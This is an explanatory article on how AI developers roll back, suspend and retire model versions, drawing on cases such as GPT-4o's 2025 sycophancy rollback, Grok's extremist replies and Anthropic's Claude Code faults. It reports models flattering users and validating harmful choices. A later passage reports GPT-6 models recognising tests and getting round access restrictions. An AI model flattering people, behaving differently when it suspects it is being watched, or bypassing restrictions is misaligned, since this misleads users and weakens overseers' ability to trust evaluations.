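# Rollback and retirement of AI model versions after a bad release

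## What a model version is, and what it means to undo a release

An AI model version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on one version until the developer trains another and moves users over to it. Each version usually has a dated identifier, such as claude-opus-4-20250514. If the new version turns out to be harmful or worse than the old one, the developer can switch users back, take the model offline for a while, or retire it for good. Customers who build products on the model can protect themselves by naming one version in their code and staying on it.

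These options are the basis for the argument that a model that changes only at discrete releases is safer than one that changes all the time, because its developer can undo a bad release. How much the developer can undo depends first on what a release includes, and a chatbot includes much more than model weights.

### The layers of a deployed model

Training produces the weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts from a pre-trained base model and fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. An update to ChatGPT often contains many small adjustments to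 this process, which staff test separately and then combine into a single model. A developer who goes back to the earlier weights therefore loses all of these adjustments, including the ones that worked.

The next part of a version is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Changing it requires no training, so developers can do it quickly, but they can also easily introduce a fault. In April 2025, while OpenAI was trying to stop GPT-4o from flattering users, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared the old and new prompts. The old one had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

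Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a cleaner example. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 16 April 2026 the company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Because the instruction had shipped alongside Opus 4.7, a programmer who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the new model. Going back to Opus 4.6 would not have fixed the problem, because the instruction hurt that model too.

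Two more faults that spring were in the product's settings and its handling of conversations. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. It reversed that on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every turn instead, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. Neither fault affected the API, the interface through which customers' own software calls a model, so the same weights gave poor results in Claude Code and normal results through the API.

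Safety classifiers are separate, smaller models that block certain requests or answers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, give malware and viral genome sequences as examples of output a developer might filter. In one of their invented scenarios, a company has offered a model for six months behind filters that work. Then a competitor's model leaks, and people use it to devise prompts that get past the filters. The first company has to pull its own model, even though its weights haven't changed since launch.

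Many chatbots also keep a memory, notes about each user that carry over between conversations. OpenAI reported that in some cases these notes had made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Changing the model version does not by itself change the notes.

The last layer is the serving software, which sends each request to a server, runs the arithmetic and picks the next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this layer. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. A separate misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong in the answer, so a user writing in English might see Thai characters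 in the reply. In the third case, engineers rewrote the code that selects words and removed a workaround from the previous December, because they believed they had found the root cause of the problem it addressed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, which could now make the system discard the most probable word.

Anthropic reversed the two faulty changes between 2 and 12 September. It also corrected the routing, and that fix reached the last cloud platform by 18 September. These were ordinary software rollbacks that restored earlier code and settings and did not involve the model weights.

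### Fixed weights and continuous learning

The weights of today's deployed models stay the same between releases. A conversation can add to the user's saved memory or the developer's logs, but it does not alter the model. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that each model identifier for the Claude 4.6 generation and later maps to a single snapshot, that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and that a changed model gets a new identifier. A developer can therefore keep the old weights and later restore the same model.

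A model may seem to change even though each snapshot stays the same, because many users reach it through an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the customer changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed the alias chat-latest at a newer snapshot on 24 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* in 2025, the company's aliases typically moved within a week of a new snapshot.

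Developers update their AI systems often. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes research by The Future Society, a civil-society group, on 143 changelogs from five large developers between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, through new features, greater capability or wider deployment, and that 4.8% focused on safety and security. The first figure covers potential risk, and the count also includes product changes, such as a new phone app, that don't change the model's weights.

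A system that learns continuously would alter its weights as it worked. Suppose such a system picks up a harmful habit on the tenth day and its operator notices on the fortieth. The operator can go back only if it saved a copy before the tenth day. Restoring a copy from the ninth day would remove the habit but also lose thirty-one days of learning. With discrete releases, the operator loses only what the latest release improved, which is a smaller loss and easier to describe.

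In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a system that could learn after release and still be restored exactly to its released version. They used compressed models that store each weight as one of sixteen codes plus a shared scale. All values in a small interval around a stored weight round to the same code. The method writes new facts only inside that interval, so rounding again gives back the released codes. The new knowledge is stored in a separate file, and subtracting that file restores the original model.

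The attraction is that tests, audits and certificates all refer to one exact file, which normal retraining would replace. However, the updated model behaves differently from the released one, and the paper does not claim that the original's validation carries over to it. Later updates also damaged what the model had learned from earlier ones. After five further updates, it retained 19.3% of its first task, or 84.8% when each update replayed some of the earlier material.

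The room inside the intervals also runs out. To make more, the operator has to round the weights again, which produces a new major version. In the experiments, this changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. The scheme for learning after release therefore still leads to discrete versions, with smaller removable updates between them. The largest model tested had 27 billion weights, and the updates added factual knowledge; changing a model's behaviour the same way is still only a possibility. Subtracting an update also removes everything the model learned from it, as rollback does in any learning system.

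### Rollback, suspension, deprecation, retirement and pinning

Rollback means sending traffic back to an earlier version after a newer one has come out. Suspension means taking a model offline with the option of restoring it later. Both can be quick. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 16 hours and that Meta pulled Galactica, a language model prone to making things up, in three days. They add that neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once other products do depend on a model.

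Deprecation and retirement are mostly routine. Deprecation is the announcement that a version will be retired on a later date, and retirement, or shutdown, is when it stops answering requests. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones and gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It has also committed to preserving the weights long term, so retirement does not destroy the model. O'Brien and colleagues reserve "decommissioning" for the further step of deleting the model and the data and systems that go with it.

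OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. Versions that customers have fine-tuned shut down with their base model.

Terms vary between companies. An earlier copy of OpenAI's policy, *Deprecations*, uses "legacy" for a model that no longer receives updates and that the company expects to deprecate at some point. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts other companies' models, uses the same word for a formal notice period, which lasts at least six months before a model's end of life, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Bedrock also sets its own dates, so a Claude model can have different retirement dates with Anthropic and Amazon.

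Customers pin a model by calling one named snapshot, so that the provider's updates do not change the model they use. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to pin among nine poor coding practices in software that relies on language models.

| Measure | Who acts | How fast | What still runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The developer | About 24 hours for GPT-4o in April 2025 | The earlier version; the newer one too, if customers can still call it by name |
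| Suspension | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours to days after the trouble starts, in the quickest cases | Other versions, if the developer leaves them up |
| Deprecation | The developer | Immediate as an announcement | The deprecated version, until its shutdown date |
| Retirement | The developer, or a cloud partner on its own dates | After notice, from two weeks to six months or more | Newer versions; sometimes the retired one, on a partner's cloud or on capacity that a customer has reserved |
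| Pinning | The customer | In advance, by changing the model name in the code | The pinned version, until its retirement |

### The argument and its five conditions

A model's weights do not change between releases, so the developer can keep a copy of each version and restore the previous one if a new one proves harmful. The argument for discrete releases is that this limits the harm from a bad release, and that a system without fixed versions lacks this protection. But being able to restore the previous version limits the harm only if five things are true.

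1. **Somebody notices the fault.** Tests, staff or users have to see that something is wrong and trace it to the new version, when the cause might equally be a prompt or a server. (See *Noticing a bad release and choosing which version is safer*.)
2. **An earlier version exists and the developer can serve it.** A file in storage is only a start, since the model also needs hardware and working software around it. (See *Switching a hosted model back to its earlier version*, *Taking a model offline, by choice or by government order* and *Pinned versions and retirement dates*.)
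3. **The earlier version is safer overall.** O'Brien and colleagues allow for doubt on this point: their definition of full market removal can include pulling previous versions as well, where it is unclear that going back would solve the problem. (See *Noticing a bad release and choosing which version is safer*, and *People attached to a retired model* for harm that a withdrawal can itself cause.)
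4. **The developer controls every running copy.** This is plausible for a hosted model, which runs only on servers that the developer or a licensed cloud provider controls. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, O'Brien and colleagues consider their restrictions largely unenforceable. (See *Open weights that have already been copied*.)
5. **The harm stops when the version stops.** Somebody may already have acted on a bad answer, or put faulty code from the model into use. (See *Outputs, data and actions that outlast the version*.)

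Fixed weights most directly affect whether an earlier version exists. A continuously learning system would also face the other four conditions, so the comparison between the two designs depends on how useful a saved version is in practice and whether fixed versions make faults easier to notice, compare and contain.

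## Switching a hosted model back to its earlier version

To undo a release, a developer has to keep the old weights, find servers to run them on, move users back to the old model, make sure the rest of the product still works with it, and check that the fault has gone. Some users will still be using the faulty version until the move is complete.

### The steps of a rollback

To return a hosted model to its earlier version, the developer needs both the old weights and a record of the other components that ran alongside them, because restoring the weights alone may not restore the old behaviour.

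Arranging servers for the old version is harder. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem explains that its models are too large for one chip, so the company divides each model across tens of chips or more. A group of chips running the new version can't answer with the old one until it has loaded the old weights. A developer could keep enough servers running the old version to switch all users back at once, but it would have to pay for two full fleets. Converting the servers in batches is cheaper but slower. Suppose a developer has 100 groups of chips in use and 10 spare. It loads the old version onto the spare groups, sends them a tenth of the traffic, reloads the ten groups this frees, and repeats the process until the whole fleet has switched, which takes ten rounds. With only two spare groups, it would take fifty.

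Moving traffic in stages also lets the developer stop if the old version misbehaves on its return. Conversations already under way need separate handling. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so follow-up messages usually go to the same server that answered the earlier ones. A user in a long conversation could therefore stay on a faulty version after new conversations have moved away from it, unless the developer moves that user deliberately. If the developer does, the restored model continues a conversation that the faulty one partly wrote. Developers already move conversations from older versions to newer ones. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

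By the time a developer decides to return to an earlier model, it has usually adjusted the rest of the product to suit the new one. Anthropic started tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before that model came out, because each model behaves slightly differently and this one tended to be wordy. The company has since added guidance for its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. Without such a rule, a rollback would leave the older model following instructions meant to correct a habit it doesn't have. The default reasoning effort is also higher for Opus 4.7 than for the other models.

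A product's tools can also depend on the model version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, it removed canvas, ChatGPT's separate workspace for writing and code, and moved those functions into the chat. Paying users could keep canvas temporarily, but only through older models. If OpenAI had needed to undo the update a week later, it would have had to decide whether to support canvas or the in-chat functions.

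The restored version will also read any notes about users that the faulty version saved to memory. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed when the model saved memories, and OpenAI did not report reviewing or clearing the memories saved under that update after rolling it back.

Finally, the developer has to confirm that the fault is gone, which requires a test that can detect it. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a few good answers prove little. If the rollback has done nothing and the fault appears in one reply in a thousand, a tester who reads 3,000 replies still has about a 5% chance of missing it. Anthropic's engineers had this problem in 2025, when a fault in the software that selects words meant the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had put a remedy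 in place for each known cause by 12 September and kept monitoring until it closed the incident on 17 September.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one rollback of model weights, that of GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts about the episode. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024.

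The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

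For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If the developer adds any one of the new signals, the candid answer still scores 0.6 points higher overall. If it adds all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. A developer who tested each change separately would not have seen this reversal.

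OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It launched because the test results and the reactions of a small group of users were good, although some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off (see *Noticing a bad release and choosing which version is safer*). Friday's release note described improvements to how the model saved memories and solved problems in science and mathematics. OpenAI later admitted that its notes had not contained enough information about the changes.

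The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item that cites Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

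OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that the company was still working on it for paid subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

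Sunday's patch was a temporary fix, as Willison pointed out, and it also confused the search for a cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden prompt before and after the rollback, and had looked for differences that might explain the flattery. Anyone who compared the two prompts could reasonably have blamed the wording of the old one, but OpenAI's explanation was about training.

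OpenAI then promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the user tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to experts who try out a model by hand, and add tests for flattery to the checks before release.
- For some updates it would run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and give feedback before launch.
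- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In the earlier post it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities. These measures are all meant to prevent a bad release or reveal one sooner, and none would make a rollback faster.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company already had a written rule against such flattery, known as sycophancy. The rule is in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Adler was worried that the company had trained and released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. The promise to block launches over behaviour partly addresses his concern, but a rule about behaviour works only if someone measures whether the model follows it.

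### What a faster rollback would have saved

To compare the value of a quicker rollback with the value of noticing the fault sooner, one can estimate the total exposure to the faulty version. For each period, multiply the share of traffic that the version handles by its harm rate and the number of users, then add up the periods:

exposure = sum over time of (traffic share × harm rate × users)

The harm rate is the extra harm per user per day compared with the earlier version. OpenAI has published neither this rate nor GPT-4o's daily number of users, so it is easier to calculate the harm in full-harm days. One full-harm day is the harm the unpatched update would do in a day if it handled all the traffic. In this unit, the number of users and the original harm rate cancel out, leaving only the timeline and the effect of the patch.

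The effect of the patch is unknown. OpenAI wrote that it was meant to remove much of the harm but gave no figure. Let *m* be the share of the harm that remained after the patch. The calculation also assumes that traffic moved steadily during the rollout and the rollback, that each took a day, and that half a day passed between the patch and the start of the rollback.

| Period | Length in days | Average traffic share | Harm remaining | Full-harm days |
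|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, Thursday to Friday | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full traffic, Friday to late Sunday | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| From the patch to the start of the rollback | 0.5 | 1 | *m* | 0.5*m* |
| Rollback, Monday to Tuesday | 1 | 0.5 | *m* | 0.5*m* |
| Total | | | | 2.5 + *m* |

If we assume *m* is 0.5, the total is 3.0 full-harm days. An instant rollback on Monday would have removed the last period and avoided 0.25 full-harm days. If OpenAI had noticed the fault a day sooner and responded the same way, it would have avoided 1.0, four times as much.

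That ranking does not depend much on the guess. If the patch did nothing and *m* was 1, an instant rollback would have saved 0.5 full-harm days, only half as much as noticing the problem a day earlier. If the patch removed 80% of the harm, the rollback would have saved 0.1. Even if every user had been back on the old version within a minute late on Sunday night, 2.5 full-harm days would already have happened.

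As an invented example, say 100 million people a day had used the updated model, and it had given one in 100,000 of them seriously bad advice each day. Over three full-harm days, 3,000 people would have received such advice. The instant rollback would have spared 250 of them, and the earlier notice 1,000.

A developer can also reduce exposure by limiting the new version's share of traffic. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of traffic from Thursday until late Sunday, exposure over those three days would have been equivalent to 0.15 days at full traffic instead of 2.5. But this helps only if the fault is visible at small scale. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. At 5% of traffic, far fewer people would have posted screenshots of the flattery, so the company might not have noticed it before releasing the update to everyone.

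The formula counts one day of flattery for ten people the same as ten days for one person, although a person who hears for ten days that a bad plan is brilliant may well come to more harm. It also assumes that the earlier version is the right baseline, but a rollback can remove only the harm that the new version added. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, identifies the restored model as the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders were receiving puzzling emails about people's intense conversations with ChatGPT in March, before the update existed.

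### Rolling back prompts and serving software

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI makes the prompt public, so users could see the fault without having to infer it from Grok's answers. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025).

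The cause of Grok's next public failure was much harder to find. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code that feeds the Grok account on X unexpectedly brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using. By the next day Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed the replies that morning, and the company switched the bot off after the update had been live for 16 hours.

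xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of the instructions and see what changes, and traced the behaviour to a few lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Two others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok went along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

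If the update handled all of Grok's replies on X from the start, 16 hours comes to about 0.67 full-harm days, less than a quarter of the GPT-4o total. The two figures compare only how long people were exposed, because a day of Grok's extremism and a day of GPT-4o's flattery don't cause the same amount of harm. Developers need to store earlier prompts so that they can return to them, but the case also shows that an error in unrelated code can then bring back the wrong one.

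Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 followed a different pattern, affecting a small share of traffic over a long time. If the share stayed at its initial 0.8% until the load-balancing change on 29 August, those 24 days add up to only 0.19 days of full traffic, or about four and a half hours. For the days after that, Anthropic has published only the peak share, 16%. Even if that peak had lasted until the company deployed its first fix on 4 September, those six days would have added 0.96 days of full traffic.

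The misrouting affected users unevenly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and sticky routing then tended to send their later messages there too. The error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic responded to the fault that could drop the most probable word by rolling back one model at a time. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and, after users reported matching symptoms, for Opus 3 on 12 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. A rollback is useful because engineers only need to suspect a change and know how to restore the earlier code, without a complete diagnosis.

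The old code only masked a deeper fault in the compiler, so Anthropic also replaced the fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words with an exact one, whose performance penalty turned out to be much smaller than it once was. The rollback gave Anthropic time to write this better fix, much as OpenAI's prompt patch gave OpenAI time to roll back its model.

### How long reversals have taken

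In the recorded cases, faults in prompts and settings lasted no less time than faults in model weights, even though prompts and settings are much quicker to change.

| Fault | Layer | Time from change to reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist replies, July 2025 | Instructions | 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off |
| Word limits in Claude Code, April 2026 | System prompt | 4 days |
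| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Weights | 5 days, including the rollout and the rollback |
| o4-mini's content flags, June 2025 | Weights | Less than a week |
| Stray foreign words in Claude's replies, August 2025 | Serving software | 8 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | Product code | 15 days |
| Shortened thinking in GPT-5.2, January 2026 | Setting | 25 days |
| Sonnet 4 requests on the wrong servers, August 2025 | Serving software | 30 days, until the first fix |
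| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Setting | 34 days |

The two slowest reversals of a setting were slow for reasons unrelated to engineering. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened the thinking time on the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thought, and did not restore it until 4 February. Users could easily have attributed a slightly worse answer to chance or a hard question.

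Anthropic, by contrast, had lowered the default effort level for Claude Code on purpose. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and in the company's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. When users complained, Anthropic first kept the new default and made the setting more visible with startup notices and an effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. The company went back to high only after more complaints. It took over a month to decide that the change had been a mistake, and it would have taken as long whatever layer the change was in.

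OpenAI released a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of its answers. Less than a week later, the company's monitoring software detected an increase in content flags, which mark possible breaches of its rules. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling the snapshot back. It did not disclose the number of flags or their cause. The case suggests that automatic monitoring can prompt a rollback without public outrage if the developer already tracks that kind of fault.

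After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised to gradually release changes that might make the model less capable, with a "soak period" in which each change runs for some time before it goes further. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. In the exposure formula, a gradual release lowers the traffic share while the company is still looking for faults, and better tests shorten the time it takes to find them.

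### Replacing a faulty version with a newer one

Developers often correct a model by releasing an update or a new model instead of restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's release notes from late April 2025 to late May 2026 record many updates and new models but only two rollbacks of model weights, GPT-4o and o4-mini. The 2026 reversals described above all concerned settings, prompts or product code. In July 2026, Meta removed a feature of its new image model, Muse Image, less than a week after introducing it. The feature let people generate images based on public Instagram accounts, and users objected that they had never knowingly agreed to this, according to Gulf News' *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. Meta could address this complaint by removing only that feature.

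In early 2026, OpenAI used forward fixes to address a fault in ChatGPT's tone. Users complained that it treated them as if they were panicking, reminding them to take a breath when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. To improve the tone, OpenAI changed the personality prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January and updated the model on 10 February. On 3 March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said "reduces the cringe", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026).

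A forward fix keeps the improvements that a rollback would undo, and the developer doesn't have to bring back old servers, prompts and tools. However, users stay on the faulty version until the new one is ready. A forty-day wait may be acceptable if the fault is an irritating tone. But by the earlier calculation, a version with the harm rate of the April 2025 update would accumulate forty full-harm days in that time, compared with three under the patch and rollback that OpenAI used.

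The newer version can also introduce other faults. OpenAI now publishes safety results for incremental updates to ChatGPT's models, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), released with the 7 October 2026 update. Three weeks later, OpenAI replaced that version of GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, with one that flattered less and wrote shorter answers. Infobae reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, the replacement made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six measures.

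## Noticing a bad release and choosing which version is safer

OpenAI checked its April 2025 GPT-4o update with offline tests, safety tests, expert testers and a small trial with real users before launching it. It still needed two days of full traffic to conclude that the model was misbehaving. Each of these checks can miss a fault, and so can complaints and outside research after a launch.

### What each signal can reveal

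An offline test runs the model on a fixed set of questions before release and scores the answers. Staff can easily repeat it and compare two versions question by question, but it measures only what somebody thought to write questions about. OpenAI later said that the April update generally did well on its offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. None of the release tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress.

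Scores also depend on how staff set up the test. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026, it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page that the figure was 2% about three hours later and then went back to 4.2%. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. On 22 September OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, its set of health questions, because of a misconfigured test, according to the change log published with the model's safety report (OpenAI, 2026). Astra's hallucination rate stayed 7 to 8 points below Sol's throughout, which suggests that comparing models under the same settings is more reliable than using either score alone.

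Models can also recognise a test. OpenAI warned in its report on the October 2026 versions of GPT-6 that the models were increasingly aware of being evaluated, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In one test, GPT-6 Sol got round an access restriction in 28% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%. The models often justified such actions by saying that the environment was synthetic. They might therefore break fewer rules in a customer's real system than in the test, though a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would break more.

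A small user trial, or A/B test, gives the new version to a few users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The users who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it, and later research helps explain why. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models sided with people over personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced they were right. A trial that measures approval will therefore tend to favour a flattering model.

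Small trials are also bad at detecting rare faults. To have an 80% chance of telling two rates apart, by the usual statistical standard, a developer needs roughly this many answers from each version:

answers needed = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of the answers they rate, and a fault in the new version adds one more thumbs-down per 10,000 rated answers. The rate rises from 1.00% to 1.01%, and the developer needs about 16 million rated answers from each version to notice. Since users rate only some answers, the trial would have to include many times more answers than that.

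Expert testers talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves. They can notice things that nobody has written a test for, and some of OpenAI's testers said that the updated GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. But they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results from tests and users. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

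The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. An article in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. It also says that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to find out what is wrong with one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one candidate model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. A model that makes them uneasy then has about a 12% chance of having a serious fault. That would be a good reason to spend another week looking for the problem, but a weak reason to scrap the model.

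Users' complaints after a release cover far more situations than any test, but they seldom show which layer of the product is at fault. Even OpenAI's staff publicly gave different explanations for a bad update, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said the company had not handled user feedback with enough nuance.

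Monitoring software, which led OpenAI to roll back o4-mini, can count rare faults across millions of conversations, but only the kinds that it tracks.

Outside researchers don't share the developer's commercial interests, but they often report late. On 28 September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which GPT-6 Astra strayed from its safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. By then OpenAI had been releasing Astra to customers for more than three weeks.

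### Faults that users can see and faults that they can't

Some faults are obvious from a single message, like Grok's extremist replies, which anyone on X could read. Flattery is a little less obvious, because the person receiving it may enjoy it, but other people recognised it in screenshots.

Factual errors are harder for users to notice. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually don't know the answer, so they can't tell when the chatbot is wrong. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. OpenAI uses software to check these answers for possible factual problems, and it reported that the share with at least one fell by 71% over two months. It has not published the results for outside review.

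Some harms build up over many conversations, none of which looks alarming alone. A lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, and a test that scores one answer at a time would not detect it. In a supplement to its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI compared the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with an update from 3 October, seven weeks later. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train the updated model to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. It reported that this reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%, which means the older version had been giving about three to five times as many.

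In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a way to find rare faults before release, according to Goargula AI News (2026). The new model answers past conversations from which users' identities have been removed. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models. The method's predictions of how often the models would misbehave after release had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If it predicted 10 bad answers in 100,000, there would be about an even chance that the true number was between 7 and 15. The method also made the models less likely to recognise that they were in a test. But the users in these conversations were replying to an older model, so a replay can't show how people would respond to the new one over several weeks.

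### Why the earlier version may not be safer

When a developer finds a fault in a new version, it has to decide whether the earlier version is better overall. OpenAI's free users had three versions of the same small model between August and October 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, then an update on 29 October that flattered less and wrote shorter answers. None was the safest in every respect.

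OpenAI reported that the 7 October version made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna on nearly every measure. It was also better than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a person keeps rewording a forbidden request in response to the model's answers. But it did worse on tests involving self-harm, gore and sexual content. On a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18, the score fell from 0.927 to 0.734. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, unacceptable answers rose from 7.3% to 26.6%.

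The 29 October update then lost some of the gains in accuracy, though it still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but Infobae reported the health scores from the company's supplement to its safety report:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
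| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
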